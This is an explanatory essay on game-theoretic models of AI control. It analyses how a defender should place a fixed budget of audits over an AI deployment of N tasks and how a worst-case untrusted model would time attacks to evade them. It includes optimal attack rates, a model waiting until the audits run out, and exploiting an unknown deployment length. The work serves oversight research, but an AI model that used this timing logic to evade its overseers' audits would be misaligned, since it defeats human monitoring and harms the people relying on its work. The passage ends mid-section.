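# Deployment length, attack timing and upfront auditing in game models of AI control

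## A deployment modelled as a fixed number of tasks

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can get useful work out of an AI model while limiting the harm it could do if it were working against them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe it as a second line of defence. Developers first try to train a model to have acceptable aims, and they use restrictions and monitoring to limit the damage if that fails. One such measure is to check some of the model's work closely. This takes expert time, so an organisation can do it for only a small share of the work and has to decide which share. Game theory suits this decision because a model that aimed at harm would take the checks into account.

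The mathematical problem is older than AI control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may make only a fixed number of inspections within a fixed period or a series of events of fixed length. The inspector might examine products leaving an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists later uses of such "inspection games", including tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution. Published analyses of AI control often assume a fixed sequence of tasks too. *Games for AI Control* (Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) models control evaluations formally as games, partly to state precisely some assumptions that earlier work had left implicit.

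### The players and the order of play

The game is between an untrusted model, which is an AI model that nobody can be sure will behave well, and a defender, which is the organisation that runs it. A deployment is the period in which one model with fixed weights (the numerical parameters set during training) receives tasks, and its length N is the number of those tasks. An attack is a deliberate harmful act by the model during one task, such as planting a flaw in a program that a user requested. An audit is a close check of one task. In the basic version of the game, an audit always reveals any attack in the task.

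Before the first task, the defender fixes an audit policy, which sets the chance of an audit for each task. Tasks then arrive one at a time. On each task, the model either works honestly or attacks, and the defender either audits the output or lets it through. Each chooses without access to the other's choice on that task.

| | Model works honestly | Model attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defender audits | One audit spent; next task | Attack caught, no harm; deployment ends |
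| Defender does not audit | Next task | Attack succeeds, harm done; next task |

In this model, a caught attack does no harm, as if the audit always came before the output took effect. Von Stengel solves a game with the same four outcomes, and in that game too, only a caught violation stops play.

The defender learns nothing from the bottom row. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) assumes that outsiders such as government bodies or journalists eventually expose the violations that an auditor misses, but the basic model has no such outsiders. An unbroken run of clean audits is therefore consistent with both a harmless model and one that attacked only on unaudited tasks.

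### A worst-case opponent

The model in this game follows whichever attack plan does the most expected harm, given the information available to it. This assumption is used to test audit policies and does not imply that any existing model plans or aims to cause such harm. Let H(σ, τ) be the expected harm when the defender uses audit policy σ and the model uses attack plan τ. The defender chooses σ to minimise the maximum of H(σ, τ) over all plans τ available to the model. If this minimised maximum is V, no model playing under the same rules can do more than V in expected harm, whatever its aims. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a player who reasons like this as extremely conservative, because she assumes that her opponent will always find the reply that is worst for her.

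Safety researchers have practical reasons for the same caution. Shah and colleagues treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", an idea from computer security, and prefer to prepare for severe risks before those risks start to look likely. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, take no position on how often training produces misaligned models. They ask how a developer could argue that a particular system is safe if misalignment is a real possibility. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) take the same stance outside AI in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which studies audits of benefit claims and credit applications. When several patterns of misreporting are stable, they judge the audit policy by the pattern that is worst for the auditor.

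A policy designed to withstand a perfect attacker may allocate its audits poorly against a weaker one. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes security games as a framework for AI oversight, acknowledges that these games assume a very strong adversary and that guarantees against weaker ones deserve study. The worst case can also be too optimistic if the analyst underestimates what the model knows. The maximum is taken only over plans that the model can carry out with the information it is assumed to have, so assuming it has less information can lower V but never raise it. A real model that knows more than assumed could therefore exceed V.

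### Committing to an audit policy first

The defender moves first and the model responds to what it sees. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and moving first can be a large advantage. In an example Conitzer uses, player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right. If player 2 goes Left, player 1 gets 1 from Up and 0 from Down. If player 2 goes Right, player 1 gets 3 from Up and 2 from Down. Up is therefore better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 1 for matching Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. Without commitment, player 2 expects Up and chooses Left, so each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to Down, player 2 switches to Right and player 1 gets 2. She does better still by committing to play Up with 49% probability and Down with 51%. Player 2 still prefers Right, and player 1's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Announcing Down without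 being bound to it would achieve nothing, since she would gain by switching to Up.

The second player, the model, sees the probability that each task will be audited, such as 1%, but cannot know which tasks will be picked.

Security research offers several reasons to assume that an adversary, here the model, knows the defender's policy. Blocki and colleagues, whose main example is a hospital that audits staff access to patient records, note that an adversary may learn the audit rule by observation or that the defender may publish it. They also cite the computer security principle that a safeguard should work even when everyone knows how it works. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual justification in security settings, which is that a defender who must choose an action every day can build a reputation for a particular mix of actions. This justification applies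 only partly to AI, because a model with no record of earlier tasks could not learn a policy by observing it, although it might come across a written description.

The assumption is plainly wrong in some settings. It fits only attackers who can observe the defender's past actions, according to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), and plainclothes police are a standard counterexample. Kim and colleagues accept that an adversary will rarely see a whole audit policy, but note that it can often learn parts of one. They keep the assumption as a "conservative design principle" because a policy that holds up when it leaks will probably hold up when it stays secret.

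How much the order of moves matters depends on the payoffs. If the game is zero-sum, so that the model gains exactly what the defender loses, Conitzer notes that the best strategy to commit to is also the best one when both sides move at once. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reports a related result, that in security games meeting a structural restriction, any strategy that is optimal under commitment is also an equilibrium strategy without it. The order matters more when catching a violation hurts both sides, as it would if the defender counted losing a useful model as a harm. Von Stengel solves a version of the inspection game for this situation. The inspector who commits uses the same inspection probabilities as without commitment but does better, because the other side now obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

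The zero-sum equivalence also assumes that players can randomise over complete plans for the game. A model that cannot tell one task from another can choose only a single attack rate, so the equivalence need not hold for it. The basic game model therefore specifies that the defender commits first and the AI model then responds.

### Additive and decisive harm

Harm is additive if each successful attack adds one unit of it. Fare dodging works this way, since twenty rides without a ticket cost the bus company twenty fares. Harm is decisive if a single successful attack causes all of it. A car crash has this structure, although it is an accident rather than an attack. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

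Inspection games have covered both single and repeated violations from the start. Dresher solved one game in which the violator intends a single violation and another in which he violates as often as he can. Von Stengel studies a mixed case, in which the reward can differ from one violation to the next. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft is the one that completes the amount needed for a bomb.

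The closest distinction in AI safety is between low and high stakes. In the essay *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over long periods. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the total outcome, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what it has done. Stakes are low when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues base their safety argument on a low-stakes setting, in which a company uses an AI research assistant internally and continues to train it during use.

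Decisive harm is high-stakes on this definition, since ρ alone is as large as the total. Additive harm can also be high-stakes. In the basic model the weights never change, so k is effectively the whole deployment, and only a caught attack stops the harm from accumulating. Christiano warns that even if each decision is minor, the world can still go badly wrong, deteriorating "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand.

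### The assumptions to be tested

The basic model rests on five assumptions, each of which could fail in practice.

- Both sides know N. Dresher's inspector faces a known number of events, and most of the later theory kept that feature. Among possible extensions, von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of periods with a random variable that counts "suspicious events".
- Tasks look alike to the model. It knows how many tasks there are but not which one it is on, much as a card player may know the size of a deck without knowing how far down the dealer has got. Such a model is position-blind, and it must use one attack rate p, the probability of attacking on any given task, from beginning to end. A position-aware model knows its place and can time its attack. The violator in Dresher's game is closer to the position-aware kind, since he can count the inspector's visits.
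- The audit budget is fixed. Das and colleagues treat this as one of two cases. In the other, the auditor may check as many claims as she likes at a set cost for each. The two come apart when the number of tasks changes, because a fixed budget gets thinner as tasks are added, while a defender who pays per audit can buy more.
- A catch ends the game. This suits arms control, and it suits an organisation that would withdraw a model after one proven attack. Other inspection games let play go on after a detected violation, which would be closer to a defender who fines, patches or restricts and then carries on.
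- The weights and the mix of tasks stay the same. Without this, an audit of task 50 may say little about task 5,000, because the defender may since have retrained the model, replaced it with a new one, or given it a different sort of work.

Perfect audits are a further simplification. Some inspection games allow for false alarms and missed violations, but the basic model does not.

### The standard case

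The worked examples use one standard case, a deployment of N = 10,000 tasks in which the defender has a budget of 100 audits, or one for every hundred tasks. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real service.

The defender can allocate the 100 audits in many ways. Upfront auditing uses them all on the first n tasks, here tasks 1 to 100, and leaves the remaining 9,900 unchecked. Uniform auditing checks each task independently with the same probability a, here a = 0.01. It keeps to the budget only on average, since the number of audits over a full deployment has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. The defender could also combine the two, auditing heavily at the start and sparsely afterwards.

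The fixed total of 10,000 tasks is the hardest figure to defend. A company that sells access to a model does not decide how many requests its customers will send. Demand might be ten times higher than planned, taking the deployment to 100,000 tasks. The company might release a better model and retire this one after task 3,000, or a fault unrelated to any attack might shut the service down the next morning. The defender must place the 100 audits without knowing which of these will happen, and the model, if it can plan at all, faces the same uncertainty. Which conclusions about when attacks occur and where to place audits still hold when N is unknown, growing or cut short?

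## The best attack rate when all tasks look alike

Upfront auditing works best against a position-blind model, which must attack at the same rate p on every task. Suppose this model knows both N and n, the number of tasks the defender audits at the start. The formulas below follow from the rules of the basic model, not from a published analysis.

### Additive harm

The model does no harm unless it gets through the n audited tasks without attacking, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. After that nobody checks its work, and it makes p(N − n) successful attacks on average. Its expected number of successes is therefore

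(1 − p)^n × p × (N − n).

A higher p means more attacks after the audits end, but a smaller chance of lasting that long. The derivative with respect to p is zero when 1 − p = np, so the best rate is p = 1/(n + 1).

With 100 audits, the best rate is one attack per 101 tasks. The model survives the audited stage with probability (100/101)^100, or about 37%, and then averages 98 successes on the remaining 9,900 tasks, so the expected total is about 36. A rate of 2% would bring only 26 expected successes, and 0.5% only 30. The average of 36 combines two very different outcomes. The defender catches the model before it does any harm 63% of the time, and otherwise suffers about 98 successful attacks.

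The best rate does not depend on N, because adding tasks to the end of the deployment multiplies the payoff from every attack rate by the same factor. The added tasks do increase the expected harm. With the same 100 audits and 100,000 tasks, the model still attacks once per 101 tasks, but the expected number of successful attacks is 366.

### Decisive harm

If one success does all the damage, the model needs to make no attack on the first n tasks and at least one on the rest. Writing q for 1 − p, the probability of this is

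q^n − q^N.

The model's probability of success is highest when q^(N − n) = n/N. For a long deployment, this makes p approximately ln(N/n)/(N − n), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the standard case, the best rate is about 1 in 2,150, and the model succeeds with probability 94.5%. It attacks too early in 4.5% of deployments and never attacks in the remaining 1%.

The model attacks much more rarely than under additive harm because it has 9,900 unaudited tasks in which to succeed once. If it used the additive rate of 1 in 101, it would succeed only 37% of the time. A longer deployment also gives it more chances, so here the best rate falls as N grows. With 100 upfront audits and a length known to both sides, the results are:

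| Tasks (N) | Best rate, additive harm | Expected successes | Best rate, decisive harm | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 101 | 3.3 | 1 in 391 | 69.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 101 | 36 | 1 in 2,150 | 94.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 101 | 366 | about 1 in 14,500 | 99.2% |

Under decisive harm, the attacker's probability of success at the best attack rate is (1 − f) × f^(f/(1 − f)), which depends only on the audited share of the deployment, f = n/N. To reduce this probability to one half, the defender must audit about 23% of all tasks. In the standard case, that means about 2,270 audits rather than 100.

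### Why the audits belong at the start

Suppose the defender places the n audits somewhere else. Take any unaudited task, and let m be the number of audits before it. The deployment reaches this task only if the model attacked none of those m audited tasks, which has probability q^m. Attacks on earlier unaudited tasks don't affect this probability, because nobody notices them. The task therefore adds p × q^m to the expected number of successes.

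Every earlier audit multiplies that contribution by q, and m cannot be larger than n. If all the audits come first, every unaudited task has n audits before it, so every contribution is as small as possible and no other placement gives a lower total.

In a deployment of three tasks with one audit, the expected number of successful attacks is higher the later the audit comes. If p is the attack rate and q is 1 − p, the expected number is 2pq when the defender audits the first task, p + pq for the second, and 2p for the third. At an attack rate of one half, these are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the standard case, if the defender saved all 100 audits for the last 100 tasks, the model would attack every time and succeed 9,900 times.

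The argument holds at every attack rate and for every N, so the defender can decide where to place the audits without predicting either. Randomising their positions does not help, because a random placement is an average over fixed placements, and none of those beats upfront auditing at any attack rate. Randomising the number of audits around the same average increases the average harm, because the extra harm in deployments with few audits outweighs the harm avoided in those with many.

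The proof is slightly different for decisive harm because only the first attack matters. That attack either succeeds or exposes the model. The chance that it falls on task i is p × q^(i − 1). This chance falls as i grows, so the defender should cover the earliest tasks.

Both proofs depend on the model attacking at the same rate on every task. A model that could wait would work honestly until the audits ran out and then attack.

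### Comparison with uniform auditing

Under uniform auditing at 1%, every attack has a 1% chance of being audited, no matter when the model makes it. On average there are 99 unaudited attacks for every audited one, so the expected number of successful attacks is 99 times the probability that the defender eventually catches the model. That probability rises with the attack rate p, so the model does best by attacking on every task. The defender then almost certainly catches it, but only after an average of 99 successful attacks.

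Upfront auditing reduces this to 36. With n audits, the exact ratio between the two is (1 + 1/n)^(n + 1), which is 2.73 for n = 100 and approaches e (about 2.718) as n grows. The defender catches the model less often than under uniform auditing, but whenever it does, it does so before the model's first successful attack.

Upfront auditing seems to help less against decisive harm. A model facing uniform audits attacks on the first task and succeeds 99% of the time. Upfront auditing lowers the success rate to 94.5%, but both rates are too high when a single attack must be prevented.

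In these calculations, a model that is caught loses only its later opportunities to attack. Blocki and colleagues also let the auditor punish a violator she catches, though this lowers her own payoff. With such a punishment, uniform auditing could deter attacks altogether, but being caught would have to be worse for the model than 99 successes are good. It is not at all clear what an organisation could do to an AI model that would be bad enough for it.

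### How many audits are worth buying

A defender who can buy audits has to weigh their cost against the harm they prevent. Let c be the cost of one audit, measured in units of the harm of one successful attack. For additive harm and a reasonably large n, the expected harm under upfront auditing is close to N/(en) − 1/e. Adding the cost of the audits gives a total of

N/(en) − 1/e + cn.

The total is smallest at n = √(N/(ec)). If an audit costs a hundredth of the harm from one attack (c = 0.01), the defender should buy 607 audits for 10,000 tasks. The expected harm is then about 5.7 and the audits cost 6.1, for a total of 11.8. Buying only 100 audits would save about 5 in audit costs but raise the total to 37.

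The number of audits grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so a deployment four times as long needs only twice as many audits. The defender audits 6% of the tasks in a deployment of 10,000 and 0.6% in a deployment of a million. The calculation counts all n audits, even though catching an attack early would make the rest unnecessary. This is the right count if the model is harmless, since the defender then performs every audit.

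Uniform auditing costs more at the same prices. The best audit probability is 1/√(cN), or 10%, which means about 1,000 audits. The audits cost 10 and the expected harm is 9, so the total is 19.

Auditors have long faced a similar trade-off. *A Bayesian Approach to Routine Decisions in Internal Auditing* (1980) suggests rules for choosing economic sample sizes when checking records costs money and the auditor may reach a wrong conclusion. In the game, part of the benefit of each extra audit is a lower attack rate, whereas taking a larger sample of routine records does not make the clerks' mistakes rarer.

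The square-root rule does not apply to decisive harm. To minimise the attack's probability of success plus the cost of audits, the defender should audit every task if doing so would cost less than about 37% (1/e) of the harm. Even if auditing every task cost as much as the harm, the best policy would be to audit about 31% of them. For a catastrophic attack, it would usually be best to audit every task, assuming there are enough competent auditors.

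### Audits that miss attacks

Real audits can fail. Let d be the probability that an audit reveals an attack when there is one, with misses independent of one another. The model now survives each audited task with probability 1 − pd rather than 1 − p, and its expected number of successes after the audited stage is

(1 − pd)^n × p × (N − n).

The best attack rate becomes 1/(d(n + 1)) when this is below 1. Otherwise, the model attacks on every task. With 100 audits (n = 100), that happens only when d is below about 1%.

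If audits catch only half of the attacks they examine, the model's best attack rate doubles to about 1 in 50, and the expected number of successes after the audited stage doubles to 72. Attacks that the auditors examine and miss add a fraction of one expected success. Including them raises the best rate by about half a percent in the standard case, which is small enough to ignore. An audit that works half the time is therefore worth about half a perfect audit, but the defender should run more of them. The square-root rule becomes √(N/(ecd)), with d = 0.5 here, and the best number of audits at c = 0.01 rises from 607 to 858.

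Weak detection is a more serious problem when harm is decisive. In the standard case, lowering d to one half raises the model's probability of success only from 94.5% to 96.9%. But extra audits can then no longer bring that probability close to zero, because a defender who checked all 10,000 tasks would still miss the decisive attack half the time.

Independence is the doubtful assumption here, because auditors who fail to recognise a certain kind of attack once will probably fail to recognise it again. Suppose there is a 99% chance that audits are perfect and a 1% chance that the auditors cannot recognise this model's attacks at all. The model does not know which is true. It can now attack on every task and expect 100 successes, because all 10,000 attacks succeed if the auditors cannot recognise them. This nearly triples the expected harm and removes the model's reason to attack less often.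 The average detection rate is still 99%, but if misses were independent, that rate would have made almost no difference to the expected harm.

The closest work on audits of strategic claimants offers little theory that applies directly to this problem. Das and colleagues list noisy or partial verification among their open questions.

### Discovery sampling in financial auditing

Financial auditors often have to decide what to conclude from a sample in which they found nothing wrong. Discovery sampling makes the sample large enough that it will probably include at least one bad item if such items occur at a specified rate. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual for US government auditors, recommends it when fraud is possible. In its example, evaluators have 500 items and consider a 1% error rate intolerable. At that rate there would be five errors, and a random sample of 225 items would have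 a 95% chance of including at least one.

By the same arithmetic, 100 audits in the standard case have a 95% chance of including a bad task only if about 3% of the 10,000 tasks are bad. The additive attacker chooses a rate of about 1%, and the decisive attacker a rate of about 0.05%. GAO lists as an advantage of discovery sampling that errors are easier to find when the error rate is higher. This advantage holds for honest mistakes, but a strategic attacker who knows the sample size will attack less often.

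Auditing standards assume that financial records already exist when the auditor draws a sample. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, auditors evaluate a sample by considering the chance that "existing" misstatements appear in it in proportion. The order in which an auditor opens 500 old invoices makes no difference. In a deployment, later attacks have not yet happened, so catching an attack early prevents them.

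A clean sample can easily mislead, even with historical records. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, distinguishes the chance that a sample will reveal a problem from the confidence an auditor should have after a clean result. The two can differ considerably, and both depend on what the auditor believed beforehand. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is an additive attacker using its best rate and a 90% chance that it is harmless. After 100 clean audits, the probability of an attacker falls to 3.9%. If the suspected attacker were decisive instead, the probability would fall only to 9.6%.

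Auditors usually expect an inventory to comply with the rules, and *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, from the same laboratory, proposes using this kind of prior information to justify smaller samples, which also saves money. Clients sometimes object to the conventional sample size, which may be around 300 items from an inventory of 1,000. The proposal is sensible when the state of the inventory does not depend on the sampling plan. Applying it to a model that might be an adversary would be dangerous, because an adversarial model would set its attack rate in response to the smaller sample.

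Upfront auditing in which any catch ends the deployment resembles a quality-control rule where a buyer accepts a batch only if the sample contains no defects. According to PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from an American national laboratory, this "accept on zero" rule uses the same probability model as discovery sampling. Other sampling plans tolerate some defects. In one of GAO's examples, clerks have typed 2,500 questionnaires into a computer, and the whole set is accepted if a sample of 180 contains no more than six faulty records. Such tolerance would be strange for deliberate attacks, since one confirmed case already shows the defender what kind of model it is dealing with.

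The quality-control tables that GAO reproduces also increase the sample more slowly than the batch. In one column, the sample is 350 for batches of up to 10,000 items and 955 for batches of up to 100,000. That is an increase by a factor of 2.7, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule. The resemblance is not evidence for the rule, because the tables balance the risk of rejecting a good batch against the risk of accepting a bad one, and nobody in that calculation chooses the defect rate in response to the sample.

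Some government audits use a fixed sample size, whatever the size of the population. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs* describe claims reviews for healthcare providers that have reached civil settlements with the US government. Older agreements require a sample of 50 paid claims and a fuller review if the net financial error rate reaches 5%. Most current ones require 100 claims and have no such threshold. Because the reviews are meant to estimate overpayments, the older rule can tolerate a low error rate. An AI developer looking for sabotage could not safely copy that threshold, since a model with access to it could keep its sabotage rate at 4% to avoid the fuller review.

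Accounting researchers recognise that audits change behaviour. Davis and Pesch (2013) found strikingly little research on how well different mechanisms prevent fraud, except on the deterrent effect of audits. The theory of inspection games models this response explicitly, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing to a game. In the position-blind game, the attacker chooses the "error rate" as a best reply to the sample, whereas a discovery sampler would take that rate as given.

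The position-blind attacker is still easier to catch than a single planted error. A random sample of 100 items from 10,000 has a 1% chance of including a given bad item, and an auditor would have to check half the items for an even chance of finding it. Auditing 23% of tasks is enough against the position-blind model because it cannot ensure that it attacks exactly once. It sometimes attacks during the audited stage and sometimes reaches the end without attacking.

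## A model that knows how many tasks remain

A model that knows where it is in the deployment can avoid both of these mistakes. If it knows that the defender audits tasks 1 to 100 and nothing afterwards, it works honestly on the first 100 tasks and attacks on the other 9,900, and every attack succeeds. A defender who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was malicious should still think so after 100 clean audits, because a harmless model would have produced the same record.

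Adding more upfront audits hardly helps, because each extra audit protects only the task it covers. With 200 audits, the number of successful attacks falls from 9,900 to 9,800.

Under uniform auditing, knowing its position does the model no good, because every task carries the same risk, and it still expects 99 successes. For additive harm in the standard case, the expected numbers of successful attacks are:

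| | Position-blind model | Position-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront auditing | 36 | 9,900 |
| Uniform auditing | 99 | 99 |

Let w be the probability that the model is position-aware. Upfront auditing does less expected harm than uniform auditing if 36(1 − w) + 9,900w is below 99, which holds when w is below about 0.64%, so the defender would have to be about 99.4% sure that the model cannot tell early tasks from late ones. Like the results for position-blind models, this threshold follows from the rules of the basic game and does not come from a published analysis.

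The defender can also split the budget by auditing the first 50 tasks and spreading the other 50 audits evenly at random over the remaining 9,950. A position-blind model can then expect about 49 successes and a position-aware one 198. This split beats upfront auditing if the chance that the model is position-aware is above about 0.13%, and it beats uniform auditing if that chance is below about a third. A defender who is fairly confident but not certain that the model is position-blind should therefore keep some audits for later.

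The threshold is very different for decisive harm, where upfront auditing is better unless the chance that the model is position-aware is above about 82%. Upfront auditing never stops a position-aware model, but it stops a model that isn't position-aware 5.5% of the time. Uniform auditing stops either kind only 1% of the time.

### Dresher's game

Dresher's inspection game has a position-aware opponent who may break the rules once. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler knows from the start how many inspections there will be and learns of each one as it happens, so he always knows how many are left.

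This literature uses different notation. Until now, n was the number of upfront audits. From here on, n is the number of periods left, each corresponding to a task, and m is the number of inspections left.

Von Stengel extends the game to a violator who intends up to k violations. In the simplest version, each successful violation costs the inspector one unit and the violator gains the same amount. A violator who is caught pays a penalty b, also in these units, and the game ends. Let v(n, m, k) be the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can. In each period, the two sides face this choice, with payoffs to the inspector:

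| | Violator obeys the rules | Violator breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1, k) | b |
| Inspector does not inspect | v(n − 1, m, k) | v(n − 1, m, k − 1) − 1 |

Three of the four cells lead to a shorter game of the same kind, so the game can be solved backwards from the last period. If there are at least as many inspections as periods left, the inspector can inspect every remaining period, so the violator obeys and the value is 0. If no inspections are left, the violator breaks the rules in every remaining period until he has used up his k violations.

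The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection, one intended violation and no penalty. The inspector can cover only one period, so the other is left open. He should inspect in the first period with probability one half, and the violation then succeeds half the time, whichever period the violator chooses.

### The general solution

Von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods, inspections and violations. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and define

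s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m − 1) + … + C(n, m).

When every violation has the same reward, the value of the game is

v(n, m, k) = −[C(n, m + 1) − C(n − k, m + 1)] / s(n, m),

and the inspector should inspect in the next period with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

The denominator s(n, m) can be read as a weighted count of all possible inspection schedules, and the numerator as the count of those that begin with an inspection. With no penalty (b = 0), all schedules have the same weight. A positive penalty gives extra weight to schedules with inspections in the final periods.

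With 10 periods, 2 inspections and no penalty, there are 45 possible schedules. Nine of them include the first period, so the inspector inspects then with probability 9/45, or 0.2, and every other period has the same overall chance of inspection. If the violator intends a single violation, 36 of the 45 schedules miss it, so the value is −0.8.

With a penalty of b = 1, the case Dresher considered, s(10, 2) is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) is 1 + 9 = 10. The probability of an inspection in the first period falls to 10/56, or about 0.18, and the value improves to −36/56, or about −0.64. Inspections shift toward the last two periods. Adding up the weights of the schedules gives a 10/56 chance of an inspection in each of the first eight periods, 12/56 in the ninth and 20/56 in the tenth.

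The inspector inspects more often at the end to remove the advantage of waiting. A violator who reaches the last period having seen only one of the two inspections knows that the other must come then, so he obeys the rules and avoids the penalty. If the inspector treated all periods alike, waiting would therefore be a better plan than violating early.

So if b is not negative, the best inspector against this opponent never concentrates his inspections at the start. Von Stengel's formula also allows b between −1 and 0, which would describe attacks that do some harm even when caught. Inspections are then slightly more likely in earlier periods, but the schedule is still nothing like upfront auditing. For example, if a caught violation did half the usual harm, each of the first eight periods would have a 21% chance of an inspection and the last would have an 11% chance.

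The rule that a catch ends the game matters too. Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a variant in which play continues. A smuggler has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days. Each day he can dump one load in the river, at a cost of 1 if he is caught, or dispose of it legally at a cost of one half. The inspector has only one inspection and should use it on the first day with probability one half. They find this surprising, since the smuggler can dump freely once the inspection has been used. But the inspector gains very little over choosing a day uniformly at random. The smuggler's expected total cost is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.975 under the uniform choice.

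### What the inspector does not need to know

The inspection probability does not depend on k, the number of intended violations. Dresher gave the values of his two games, one with a single violation and one with as many as possible, but did not work out the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had done so, he would probably have noticed that they were the same.

The backward calculation assumes that the inspector learns after each period whether a violation took place, which is unrealistic for periods he did not inspect. But his best schedule is the same whether or not one took place, so he can follow it without this information. The defender of an AI deployment can do the same, and doesn't need to decide whether the harm is additive or decisive. Von Stengel shows that the schedule also stays the same when some violations are worth more than others, as long as the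 penalty for each is proportional to its reward. This condition always holds when there is no penalty, as in the basic model.

In the standard case, the solution is to audit 100 of the 10,000 tasks, chosen at random. The audits divide the 9,900 unaudited tasks into 101 gaps with an average length of 98. A model that attacks from the beginning succeeds on every task in the first gap and is then caught. If it waits until all the audits are over, it succeeds on every task in the last gap. No plan averages more successful attacks than one gap's worth, so the expected harm is 98 attacks, about one fewer than with independent 1% audits.

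With the best policy against each, the defender can hold a position-blind model to 36 expected successes and a position-aware one to 98. Position-awareness therefore nearly triples the harm a model can do when the defender has prepared for it. It multiplies the harm by more than 270 if the defender uses upfront auditing and has not prepared for a position-aware model.

If both sides move simultaneously, position-aware and position-blind models start out attacking at the same rate. Von Stengel finds that, with no penalty, a violator who wants to break the rules as often as possible does so in the first period with probability 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of audits, however long the game is. With 100 audits, that is 1 in 101, the same as the best rate for a position-blind model under additive harm. The position-aware model then attacks more often after each audit it passes, until it attacks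 half the time when one audit is left and on every task when none are left.

Dresher's violator also sees the inspections, but an AI model may not. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish site visits, which the operator can observe, from instruments and remote surveillance, which he may not be able to. If 100 tasks are chosen for audit completely at random, the worst case is the same whether or not the model can see the audits, because a model that cannot see them can still attack immediately for an expected 98 successes.

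### An inspector who announces the schedule

In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce his inspection probabilities in advance, which later authors call inspector leadership. The other side has promised to obey the rules, so it cannot openly threaten to break them.

The announcement helps when even a caught violation hurts the inspector, for instance because a treaty collapses. At the probabilities in von Stengel's solution, the violator gains as much by waiting as by breaking the rules now. The inspector prefers him to wait, and could make waiting strictly better for him by raising the probability of inspection slightly. The violator therefore obeys the rules until the last inspection is over, then breaks them in every remaining period, up to the number of violations he intended.

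In the example with 10 periods, 2 inspections and b = 1, suppose that the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a successful one. His expected loss from a single intended violation is then 0.89 without a binding announcement and 0.64 with one. The violator's expected gain is 0.64 in both cases.

An inspector in this position never finds a violation. The inspections work by delaying violations, and all the harm comes after the last inspection. If a position-aware model behaved this way in the standard case, the defender would complete 100 clean audits and then suffer 98 successful attacks on average. She could easily take the clean record as a reason to stop checking. However, the model can only follow this plan if it can tell when the audits have finished. The game assumes it can, but how much a deployed model can know about its position is an empirical question.

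### A plan for 10 periods when there are 20

All these schedules assume that the inspector knows when the game ends. Suppose that he plans for 10 periods and uses both inspections in them, but the game goes on for 20. A violator who knows this can obey the rules until the second inspection and then break them in every remaining period. With no penalty, the expected numbers of successful violations are:

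| Inspector's plan | Actual length | One intended violation | As many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 10 periods | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 20 periods | 20 periods | 0.9 | 6 |
| 10 periods | 20 periods | 1 | 12.7 |

Doubling the length of the game would have done only moderate damage if the inspector had known about it. Because he didn't know, a violator who wants a single violation is certain to succeed, and one who wants as many as possible does more than twice the harm he could have done against the right plan for the longer game. A heavier penalty would not help in the case shown in the last row, because the violator there runs no risk of being caught.

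The violator doesn't have to know the true length in advance either. If he waits for the last inspection anyway, like the violator in Maschler's game, he gets the 10 extra periods without planning for them.

The effect is much larger when a deployment runs ten times longer than planned. If a defender spreads 100 audits at random over the first 10,000 tasks and the deployment runs to 100,000, the last 90,000 tasks are unprotected, and a position-aware model can expect about 90,100 successes. If she had spread the same audits over all 100,000 tasks, it could have expected only 989. For a model that can wait, a random schedule that stops too early is upfront auditing with a longer audited stage. The defender could avoid the problem by auditing 1% of tasks throughout the deployment, but she would then need about 1,000 audits.

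### Nursing homes and restaurants

The game assumes that the inspected party adjusts its conduct to the risk of inspection, and there is good evidence that some organisations do. State agencies inspect US nursing homes without notice, at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) studied how the homes behave between inspections. They built an index of effort from daily payroll records and information about patients' care, and compared each home's effort at different times since its last inspection.

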